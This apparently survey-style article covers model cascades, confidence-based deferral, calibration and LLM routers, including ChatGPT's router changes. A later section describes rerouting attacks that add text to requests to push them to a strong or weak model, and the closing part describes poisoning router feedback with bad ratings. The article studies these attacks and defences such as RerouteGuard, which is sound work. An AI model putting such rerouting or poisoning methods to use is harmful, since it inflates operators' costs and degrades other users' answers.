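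Cascades can save substantial time and money. *Intern-Decision* (2026) describes one that sent 42 of 111 hard test questions to a larger model. The cascade answered 87.4% correctly, compared with 73.9% for the small model and 89.2% for the large one, and took an estimated 140 seconds instead of 300. In automated grading, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports that a cascade cut costs by 76% and median response time by 61% compared with always using the large model.

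### What the small model's confidence leaves out

A call is worth making only if the large model is more likely to be right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule defers an input when

P(large model is right | x) − P(small model is right | x) > c,

where c is the cost of a call, expressed as the gain in accuracy that would justify it. The small model's confidence estimates only the second probability.

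Suppose the small model has a 50% chance of answering question A correctly and a 30% chance on question B, while the large model's chances are 90% and 25%. If the budget allows one call, a confidence rule defers B, because the small model is less likely to get it right. This lowers the chance of a correct answer to B by 5 percentage points, whereas deferring A would have raised the chance for A by 40. This can happen when the large model is a specialist. A confidence rule also wastes calls on questions whose labels are random, because neither model can do better than chance.

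If the large model is equally reliable on every input, the small model's confidence is enough to decide when to call it, provided that this confidence correctly ranks inputs by how likely the small model is to be right. Otherwise, Jitkrittum and colleagues recommend training another model to predict how much a call would help. They found that this works much better than confidence alone when the large model is a specialist, the labels are noisy or the data has shifted.

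### Cascades on damaged images

*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tests how damaged images affect deferral. Its cascades, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, combine a small convolutional network with a ResNet-18 and use a threshold of 0.7.

They fine-tuned the small network with Gatekeeper, the method that Rabanser and colleagues developed to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. Its loss is

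α·L_right + (1 − α)·L_wrong.

L_right is the cross-entropy on images the network classifies correctly, so reducing it raises confidence on those images. L_wrong is the KL divergence from a uniform guess on images it misclassifies, so reducing it lowers confidence on them. Mitra and colleagues chose α = 0.9 for the main tests. On clean images, the cascades reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on CIFAR-100, about 2 to 3 points below the ResNet-18 alone.

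#### Overconfident acceptance

The first test added noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts at five levels of severity. Mitra and colleagues measured routing with a deferral score that is 1 if the gate defers images in the ideal order and 0 if it defers them at random. On CIFAR-10, noise reduced this score from 0.69 to about 0.35. The ResNet-18 was still 84% accurate at the mildest noise level, but the cascade was at most about 58% accurate at any noise level.

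Mitra and colleagues estimate that bad routing lowered the cascade's accuracy by about 19 points that the large model could have recovered. The exact loss is uncertain because some of their figures conflict. For example, they report that the small network is 67% accurate under mild noise, but say this is 27 points below 84%, when the difference is 17.

On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both networks to below 10% accuracy. Better deferral could not have helped much there, because the large model was no longer a useful fallback.

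A second test used 30-frame sequences in which the damage builds up gradually. The table shows percentages, with ranges across the kinds of damage.

| Dataset | Deferred, clean | Deferred, damaged | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.5 | 34–39 | 92.2 | 80–85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.7 | 59–62 | 74.4 | 51–59 |

The gates sent fewer images to the larger networks as the small networks became less reliable. Predictions also changed less often from one frame to the next, up to 76% less often under weather effects on CIFAR-100. An operator who monitored only prediction stability would have concluded that the cascade was improving.

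*CLOSER* (2026) reports a similar failure in a robot that searches for objects and checks images to decide whether it has found the right one. With a threshold chosen on familiar data, the deferral rate fell from 81.4% to 46.8% on the most unfamiliar data, and the rate of stopping at the wrong object rose from 12.6% to 23.4%. With a model trained to give "uncertain" as a third answer, that rate rose only from 7.5% to 9.8%.

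#### Needless deferral

Shifted data can also make a small model underconfident, so that it defers inputs it would have got right. Mitra and colleagues mention this failure but do not measure it, and every deferral rate they report for damaged images fell.

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), error rates at new environmental monitoring sites ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%, but a confidence rule sent only 8.2–35.6% of cases for review. Another gate, which defers any input that differs too much from the training data, sent every case. At the site with the lowest error rate, about two-thirds of this second gate's reviews were unnecessary. Reviewing everything was still the cheapest option at eight sites, assuming the reviewer never made a mistake.

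As a compromise, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) proposes a separate threshold for each known type of input and a conservative one for unfamiliar inputs. This limits the damage from a single badly placed threshold but requires a way to recognise each input's type.

Needless deferral removes the savings that justify a cascade. Mitra and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in CO₂ emissions on CIFAR-100, but their cascade ran the large model on 79% of clean images, so avoided calls can explain a saving of only about a fifth. They also report lower emissions for the cascade than for the small network alone, even though the cascade runs that network on every image, so the emissions estimates are probably unreliable.

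### The right order and the right numbers

A confidence signal that ranks images well can still fail if the threshold is badly set, as one of Mitra and colleagues' results on clean images shows. With α = 0.1, the CIFAR-10 cascade had a deferral score of 0.86, better than the 0.69 for α = 0.9, but its accuracy was only 58.4%. The large model misclassifies 5.9% of all images, so the small network must have misclassified at least 36% of all images with a confidence at or above the threshold of 0.7.

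A signal ranks well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is again ROC-AUC (AUC below), here the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual frequency of right answers.

A cascade that always defers the least confident 30% of inputs only needs confidence scores that rank inputs well by how likely the small model is to be right. *ORXE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chain of image classifiers can route well with uncalibrated confidence because its method searches for suitable thresholds. But the scores must also be calibrated if an operator wants to accept only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, or to weigh the chance of an error against the price of a call.

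#### Why one correction cannot change the order

Suppose three answers have scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, and only the second is right. A correction might change the scores as follows.

| Answer | Right? | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C | No | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The average score falls from 0.80 to 0.33, which matches the share of right answers. But A still has the highest score, so a router that picks the most confident answer still picks a wrong one. The AUC also stays at 0.5, because B scores above one wrong answer and below the other.

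Any increasing correction h preserves the order of the scores, since s_A > s_B implies h(s_A) > h(s_B). The correction does change which inputs pass a fixed threshold. At 0.7, the router accepts A and B before the correction and nothing afterwards, but raising the threshold on the original scores to 0.96 would have had the same effect. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such a correction leaves the set of accepted inputs unchanged for any given acceptance rate.

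Changing the order requires more information or different corrections for different cases. For example, if B came from a model known to be underconfident, correcting each model separately could put B first.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two classes. Suppose the class probabilities are 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 for one image and 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for another. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The top probabilities become 0.47 and 0.52, so the second image now ranks above the first. Such changes usually have little effect. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but barely improved the choice of which predictions to accept. Averaging five separately trained networks improved that choice most, because it changes the order in which predictions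 are ranked.

### Choosing the most confident agent

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) audits a system in which several language-model agents discuss a problem. Before each turn, every agent privately gives an answer and a confidence, and the most confident agent speaks. The main experiment used three copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. The other experiments replaced the problems with a biology test, the model with Gemma 4 31B, or both.

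The agents were overconfident in all four settings. On mathematics, gpt-oss-120b's stated confidence averaged 79%, but its accuracy was 52%. Jiang and colleagues corrected the confidence scores with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, so it can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two scores. They fitted the correction on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

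The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after this correction, the AUC of the original scores, and how often two routers picked a correct answer.

| Setting | ECE before | ECE after | AUC | Most confident | Random valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 0.278 | 0.008 | 0.721 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss, biology | 0.167 | 0.023 | 0.637 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
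| Gemma, biology | 0.438 | 0.008 | 0.537 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 0.443 | 0.001 | 0.440 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

In the first setting, the correction almost eliminated the calibration error but changed the AUC only from 0.721 to 0.720. In the two Gemma settings, choosing the most confident agent did 5.6 and 11.2 points worse than choosing at random among valid answers. On mathematics, Gemma's AUC was below 0.5, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

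Gemma's mathematics scores also had the lowest calibration error after correction, at 0.001. The correction had replaced them with values close to 0.49, the share of correct answers, so they were almost useless to a router choosing between agents.

AUC compares answers to all the problems, whereas the router chooses between answers to the same problem. Confidence can be higher on easy problems without showing which agent is right on a given one. This may explain the odd biology result for Gemma, where the AUC of 0.537 was slightly better than chance. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues trained a router that had an AUC of 0.806 but picked a right answer only 49.9% of the time in the first setting. Its strongest feature was the discussion round number, which is the same for every agent at a given turn.

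Random choice may have done better partly because it drew only from valid answers, while the original system could select an agent whose answer was unusable. Jiang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the individual settings. In the first setting, the routing rule could make little difference, because even perfect routing would have been right only 54.9% of the time.

Correcting the scores is more useful when a threshold decides which answers to accept. On mathematics with gpt-oss, 75% of answers had an original score of at least 0.7, and 59% of those were right. After the correction, only 14% scored at least 0.7, and 91% of those were right. Jiang and colleagues did not rerun the discussions with corrected scores, so the effect on the final answers is unknown.

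#### How ranking affects the gain from deferral

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) compared small decision models on 600 questions about what to do next in the video game Doom. A model with low confidence in its answer could defer to a larger model that reasons before answering. The table shows four small models of similar accuracy. The last column is the gain in accuracy from deferring the least confident 30% of decisions instead of a random 30%.

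| Small model | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 56% | 0.16 | 0.89 | +15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 59% | 0.29 | 0.77 | +5 |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.28 | 0.61 | −1 |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.21 | 0.60 | −2 |

The least accurate of the four small models gained the most. Deferring 30% of its decisions to the large model raised accuracy from 56% to 75%, above the 69% that the large model reached alone. Across nine small models, each tested with two orderings of the answer options, the rank correlation between AUC and the accuracy gain from deferring was 0.87.

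The base Laya model's confidence is a coarser signal than its AUC suggests. The model was right on 98% of the questions where the correct answer was to fight and on none where it was to leave, and it was less confident on the second kind. Among questions of the same kind, its confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. The difference in confidence between kinds is enough for a cascade when accuracy also varies so much between them. Shuffling the answer options reduced the gain from 15 to 7 points, so part of the signal came from the order of the options.

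A gate cannot always use a small model's entropy to detect wrong answers. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a case where right and wrong answers had the same near-zero entropy. For both, the model gave almost all the probability to one word at each step, so no threshold could separate them.

### When a robot should consult a slow module

Some robots combine a fast controller, which acts at every step, with a slower model that they consult occasionally. Zhang (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, treats each consultation as a decision about cost. The robot should call the slow module if

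(chance that the fast controller is failing) × (benefit of a correction) > cost of a call.

If a correction is worth 0.5 and a call carries a penalty of 0.2, the robot should call the larger model whenever the chance of failure is above 40%. This rule needs a calibrated estimate of that chance. If the estimate were double the true chance, the robot would start calling at a true chance of 20%, where the penalty is larger than the expected benefit.

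Zhang tested the idea in a simple simulation in which failures come in bursts. Calling the slow module every fourth step gave a success rate of 76.2%. A gate that used estimated risk to decide when to call it reached 82.5% with about the same number of calls.

To test how much noise in the estimate the gate can tolerate, Zhang replaced the estimate with a random number on a growing share of steps. The gate's advantage over the fixed schedule in this test was 4.1 points with no replacements, 3.4 points with 30% of the steps replaced, and 0.6 points with 80% replaced, the last of which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zhang concludes that the gate tolerates random estimates on up to about half of the steps.

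The fixed schedule never uses the estimate, so noise in the estimate doesn't affect its success rate, and a good estimate can't improve it. Suppose the fast controller would fail on ten consecutive steps out of 100. Calling the larger model at every fourth step makes 25 calls, two or three of which fall on those ten steps. A gate with a perfect signal could cover all ten with ten calls. If the signal is pure noise, 25 calls at random would cover 2.5 of the ten on average, about the same as the fixed schedule.

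The simulation probably overstates how much noise a gate can tolerate in practice. Zhang readjusted the threshold at each noise level to keep the number of calls about the same, so the test mainly measures how well the gate ranks inputs. With a fixed threshold, noise could also cause the gate to make far too many or too few calls.

#### What a weak signal can buy

Zhang also derives how many calls a signal with a given AUC can save. Suppose the risk scores of failing and successful cases follow bell curves of equal width. A gate that skips a share m of the calls in failing cases can then skip a share

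Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC))

of the calls in successful ones, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With an AUC of 0.64 and m = 20%, this is 37%. With an AUC of 0.5 it is 20%, the same as for a fixed schedule that skips one call in five.

In recordings of 929 runs of the robot system RoboICL, a simple gate with an AUC of about 0.64 could have skipped up to 33% of all calls while missing no more than 20% of the calls in failing runs. A predictor that used statistics from the whole run reached an AUC of 0.93, largely because failed runs last longer. It reached only 0.62 when limited to the first few decisions, the information available at the time.

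*ReDAct* (2026) describes language-model agents that call a large model when a small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which is set using runs of the small model alone. Once the agent starts calling the large model, it reaches different situations and the small model's uncertainty scores shift, so the same threshold no longer produces the intended number of calls. Adjusting the threshold during a warm-up period that includes calls to the large model could correct this.

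A gate that calls the slow module at the right time can still lower performance if the module's output is bad. In Zhang's tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, the gate called the slow module when the robot had stalled, as intended. The slow module then rewrote the robot's instructions, and the success rate across the variants of this approach was 43%, compared with 58% for the fast controller alone.

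## Routers that choose between language models

A cascade runs its small model on every request before deciding whether to call the large one. A router picks one model based on the request alone, and only that model answers. This avoids running the small model on hard requests, but the router has to choose without seeing an attempted answer.

The savings depend on the price difference and on how many requests go to the expensive model. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, calculate them for two models. If the expensive model costs ρ times as much per request and receives a share φ of the requests, routing cuts the total cost by a factor of

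R = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

compared with always using the expensive model. Their illustrative prices are 1.5 cents and 0.06 cents per request, so ρ = 25. Sending 5% of requests to the expensive model then makes the system 11.4 times cheaper. With 2% the factor is 16.9, but only if all requests are about equally long. If that 2% use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the factor drops to 1.46.

The router also has to predict which requests the cheap model will get wrong. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one 99%, and the operator wants 98%. A router that can't predict these errors has to send 89% of requests to the expensive model, which makes the system only 1.12 times cheaper. A router that predicted them perfectly would have to send only about 9%, which would make the system about 8 times cheaper.

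### What routers predict

Many routers estimate a win rate, the probability that the stronger model would give the better answer, and choose that model if the win rate reaches a threshold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested four such routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project:

- A classifier built on BERT, a small language model, outputs probabilities for a strong win, a tie and a weak win. If these are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the win rate is 0.4.
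- A matrix factorisation router gives each model a score for the request and applies a sigmoid to the difference.
- A similarity router finds past requests that resemble the new one and checks which model people preferred on them, giving the closest matches the most weight.
- A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B predicts how good the weak model's answer would be on a scale from 1 to 5. The win rate is the probability of a score below 4.

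The first three predict a preference between two models. The Llama router predicts only the weak model's quality, so, like a confidence threshold, it will send a request to the strong model even if the strong model would also fail. A router that scores only the complexity of a request has the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. For each benchmark, they set the threshold at the router's median win rate, so that half the questions went to each model. The table shows these medians next to the two models' scores, which are percentages except on MT-Bench, where they are ratings out of 10.

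| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Mixtral | BERT | Matrix | Similarity | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 73 | 60 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 58 | 14 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| MT-Bench, open questions | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

GPT-4o leads the other model by 13 points on MMLU and 44 on GSM8K, but the similarity router's median score is nearly the same on both benchmarks, and the BERT router's is lower on GSM8K. A single BERT threshold of 0.57 would send more than half of the MMLU questions to GPT-4o but fewer than half of the GSM8K questions, where GPT-4o helps more. Both models' GSM8K results are unusually low for school mathematics, so some of the 44-point lead may come from how the answers were scored. The medians also don't show how well a router ranks questions within one benchmark.

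### GPT-5's launch in August 2025

At launch, GPT-5 in ChatGPT consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router based its choice on the conversation's type and complexity, whether it needed tools, and the user's explicit intent, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on cases where users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness. When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the models handled their remaining queries.

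Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that the router was meant to replace a menu of models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a "very confusing mess". Users soon complained about simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. Altman wrote on 8 August, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), that "the autoswitcher broke" the day before and was out of action for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also announced changes to the decision boundary so that users would get the right model more often.

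Altman's post therefore describes two problems. In an outage, the router makes no decision and requests go to a default model. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reported that some queries did not reach the reasoning model, so the default was probably the fast model. A working router can also make wrong decisions, either because it misjudges a request or because its threshold is badly set.

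An operator can usually tell an outage from routing mistakes by looking at the logs. If 30% of requests normally go to the reasoning model, an outage might suddenly cut this share to zero, even for users who explicitly ask for more thought. When the router is working but makes mistakes, the share can stay at 30% even though some of those requests should have gone to a different model.

The remedies differ too. An outage requires a repair and a sensible default. Lowering the threshold helps if the router ranks requests well but sends too few to the reasoning model. Suppose instead that it ranks them badly, scoring a hard puzzle at 0.45 and an easy question full of technical terms at 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 sends the puzzle to the reasoning model, but the easy question still goes there as well. To send only the puzzle, the router has to score it above the easy question.

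The complaints do not show how much either problem contributed. Axios noted that the fast model was much less of an advance than the reasoning model, so some bad answers may have come from correct routing to a model that wasn't good enough. Goldman reports that Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, suspected but couldn't confirm that the router sometimes split one query between models whose answers contradicted each other.

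OpenAI soon restored some manual control. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes a menu that let users bypass the router. OpenAI also brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users.

### How ChatGPT routes requests in late 2026

Over the following year, OpenAI removed most automatic switching from ordinary chats. In December 2025 it ended switching for users on the Free and cheap Go plans and sent their questions to the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed this to cost, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* emphasised that people expect fast answers. In March 2026, OpenAI moved the automatic option for paying users into a settings menu, according to a release note copied in Devicebase's *Updates to the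 model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

On 14 September, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that Plus and Pro users would also lose automatic switching from Instant to Thinking. The table, based on OpenAI's help pages from October and November, shows how users of each plan get more thinking in chat.

| Plan | How a request gets more thinking |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | The user selects Think |
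| Plus and Pro | The user selects a higher level |
| Business | The user selects a higher level, or ChatGPT adds reasoning automatically if a setting allows it |
| Enterprise and Edu | The user selects a higher level, except in workspaces set up for medical routing |

Plus and Pro no longer use the explicit-intent signal either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated in October that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" does not change the thinking level on these plans.

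Two kinds of automatic switching remain in chat. The first is a safety measure that OpenAI began testing in September 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it might switch models for individual messages that are sensitive or emotional (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The second applies when users reach a usage limit. For example, OpenAI switches users of the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the medium level when they reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro.

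Paying users now mostly choose a level of effort. When they select GPT-6, the same model, GPT-6 Sol, runs at every level from Instant to Extra High. OpenAI had already set out, in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, to make higher effort feel like extra time rather than a different mode. Using one model should reduce differences in tone between levels, though a hard question may still get a worse answer on Instant.

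Automatic model choice has meanwhile returned in ChatGPT with "dots", OpenAI's assistants that keep working on a task between conversations. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reported on 3 November that dots would choose between models such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra by themselves, even for different parts of the same task. Choosing a model by hand is less practical for dots because the user may be away while they work.

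### Attacks that change the route

A user who wants the best answer at the lowest price has a reason to mislead a router. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) showed that adding a short piece of text to almost any request could make routers send it to the strong model. The attack worked on open-source and commercial routers, including ones whose workings the attacker did not know, and it did not reduce the quality of the answers. Simply asking the routers they tested to treat a request as complex did not work well.

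Shafran and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this. An attacker might run up the costs of a company that uses a router. A customer might use the company's service to get the strong model below its normal price, which the researchers call arbitrage.

Suppose an application charges 1 cent per request and pays 3 cents for each request sent to the strong model and 0.2 cents for each sent to the weak one. If 20% of requests go to the strong model, the average cost is 0.76 cents and the application makes a profit. A customer whose requests all go to the strong model costs the application 3 cents per request, 2 cents more than the customer pays. Once such customers send about 11% of the requests, the application loses money.

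An attack that sends every request to the strong model multiplies the operator's cost by R, the same factor by which the router had reduced it. With a price ratio of 25, R is 1.9 if the router normally sends half of its requests to the strong model, and 11.4 if it normally sends 5%.

Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on the Llama router succeeded every time on nearly all benchmarks, and concluded that existing routers are highly vulnerable, especially to attacks that raise costs. One likely reason is that the added text often resembled a complex request, which these routers send to the strong model.

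Attackers can also push requests towards the weak model. This wouldn't improve a user's own answers, so Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker intercepts other people's requests. The harm depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. Sending every question to Mixtral instead of GPT-4o would reduce accuracy from 73% to 60% on MMLU and from 58% to 14% on GSM8K.

#### Detecting altered requests

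RerouteGuard checks each request before it reaches the router. It pairs the request with several known normal ones, and a trained detector judges whether the two requests in each pair are the same kind. If most pairs don't match, RerouteGuard treats the request as an attack. Zhang and colleagues report that it detects more than 99% of existing rerouting attacks, with an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% across four benchmarks.

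That false-alarm rate can still be a problem if attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, a 2.5% rate would flag about 2,500 normal requests, so only about 4% of the flagged requests would be attacks. Rejecting every flagged request would turn away many honest users. Sending flagged requests to the weak model would be milder, but it might most reduce the quality of answers to genuine hard questions, because attacks tend to resemble them.

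The detection rate also applies to attacks that were not designed to evade RerouteGuard. Shafran and colleagues found that a filter for unnatural text could catch their basic attack but not a version adapted to look more natural. They also discuss flagging users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often. This method doesn't depend on recognising the added text, but it could also flag people who regularly ask hard questions.

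### Routing on information the user does not write

Text is a weak signal for a router when the user benefits from a particular route, because the user can change it with almost no effort. Forging a signal in the fraud graphs required adding or deleting links. Many routers also estimate difficulty from the request's text alone, so they can fail to distinguish an honest user with a hard question from a customer seeking a bargain.

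A service can reduce users' incentive to mislead the router by letting them choose the thinking level themselves. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro users can select a higher level, but higher levels have usage limits, so a user who uses them on easy questions has less of the allowance left for hard ones. The service no longer has to guess what the user wants, and the limits control costs, although users may choose badly.

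Elbakoury and colleagues recommend that routers use metadata that the application controls instead of the user's text. For example, a coding tool could send requests from its "rename" button to a cheap model and those from its "find the bug" button to a strong one. Adding text to a rename request would then not change which model receives it. Users could still press the wrong button, but the application can limit how often they use the one that calls the strong model.

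Routers can also use metadata to protect a small group of important requests. Suppose a cheap model is right on 99% of requests but always wrong about drug interactions, which make up the other 1%. A target of 99% average accuracy would let the router send everything to the cheap model. Elbakoury and colleagues therefore suggest separate quality targets for different groups of requests, or a fixed rule that always sends certain groups to the strong model. A pharmacy application could apply such a rule to requests from its interaction checker without analysing their wording.

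A rule based only on metadata treats all requests from the same feature alike, so it can't send only the hard ones to the strong model. Suppose 20% of the questions sent to a feature for explaining contracts are hard, and the strong model costs 25 times as much per request as the weak one. If a request to the weak model costs 1 unit, a perfect text-based router would spend an average of 0.2·25 + 0.8·1 = 5.8 units per request. A metadata rule has to either spend 25 units on every request or give the hard questions to the weak model.

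A compromise is to use metadata to limit which models a request may use, then have the router choose among them based on the text. If trial accounts can use only the two cheapest models, altering the text can't get their requests sent to the most expensive one. Paying customers would still benefit from routing by difficulty, and the operator would know the maximum cost of an attack from a trial account.

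### When a router learns from its own decisions

The data used to improve a deployed router usually depend on its earlier choices. After the router picks a model, it can learn how good that model's answer was, but not what the other model would have answered. Routers inside mixture-of-experts models likewise don't learn during training what the experts they didn't pick would have produced.

A router that collects evidence only about the models it uses can preserve a mistake indefinitely. Suppose a router uses the cheap model for a type of question only if at least 80% of its past answers were good. The cheap model answers 90% of legal questions well, but by bad luck it answers only seven of the first ten well. The router then sends all legal questions to the expensive model, so it collects no more evidence about the cheap one and its estimate stays at 70%. A model that answers 90% of questions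 well has about a 7% chance of giving seven or fewer good answers in ten, so a router that handles many types of question will probably make this mistake on some of them.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the cheap model, tends to correct itself because the router keeps using that model and recording its failures. If the model's true rate of good answers is 60% but nine of its first ten are good, the router's estimate falls, on average, from 90% to 80% after about five more questions. Without intervention, such a router will therefore tend to overuse the expensive model.

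*RouterWorld* (2026) tests routers under these conditions. It stores every model's result on each request but shows the router only the result of the model it chose. The router first trains on data from random choices. It then handles a batch of requests, trains on the new results along with the earlier data, and repeats the process with another batch. The stored results can be used to measure what the router missed, which a real service's logs don't record.

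The usual remedy is to try the other model occasionally. If the router in the example sent 2% of 1,000 legal questions to the cheap model at random, it would get 20 new results, about 18 of them good. With the original seven out of ten, that makes 25 out of 30, or 83%, and the router would start using the cheap model again. However, some users get a worse answer during the trial.

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains a router using only the score and cost of the chosen model, and lets users set how much each counts. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) instead has two models answer the same request and learns from which answer the user prefers. This gives a direct comparison, but the service has to pay for two answers.

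The signals OpenAI listed for GPT-5's router have different weaknesses. A user's switch from the fast model to the reasoning model suggests that the fast answer was inadequate, but a good answer from the reasoning model doesn't show that the reasoning model was needed. Preferences may also reflect tone or speed, so measured correctness is a useful check when a question has a verifiable answer.

Rerouting attacks can contaminate these data. If altered requests reach the strong model and get good answers, those routes will look successful in the logs, even where the weak model would have done as well. Users could also poison the data by deliberately giving the cheap model bad ratings. Elbakoury and colleagues also raise the risk of data poisoning. If the bad ratings push the cheap model's estimated quality below the router's threshold, the router will send everyone's requests of that type to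 the expensive model. Without random trials, it would never collect the honest ratings needed to reverse the change, even after the attackers had left.
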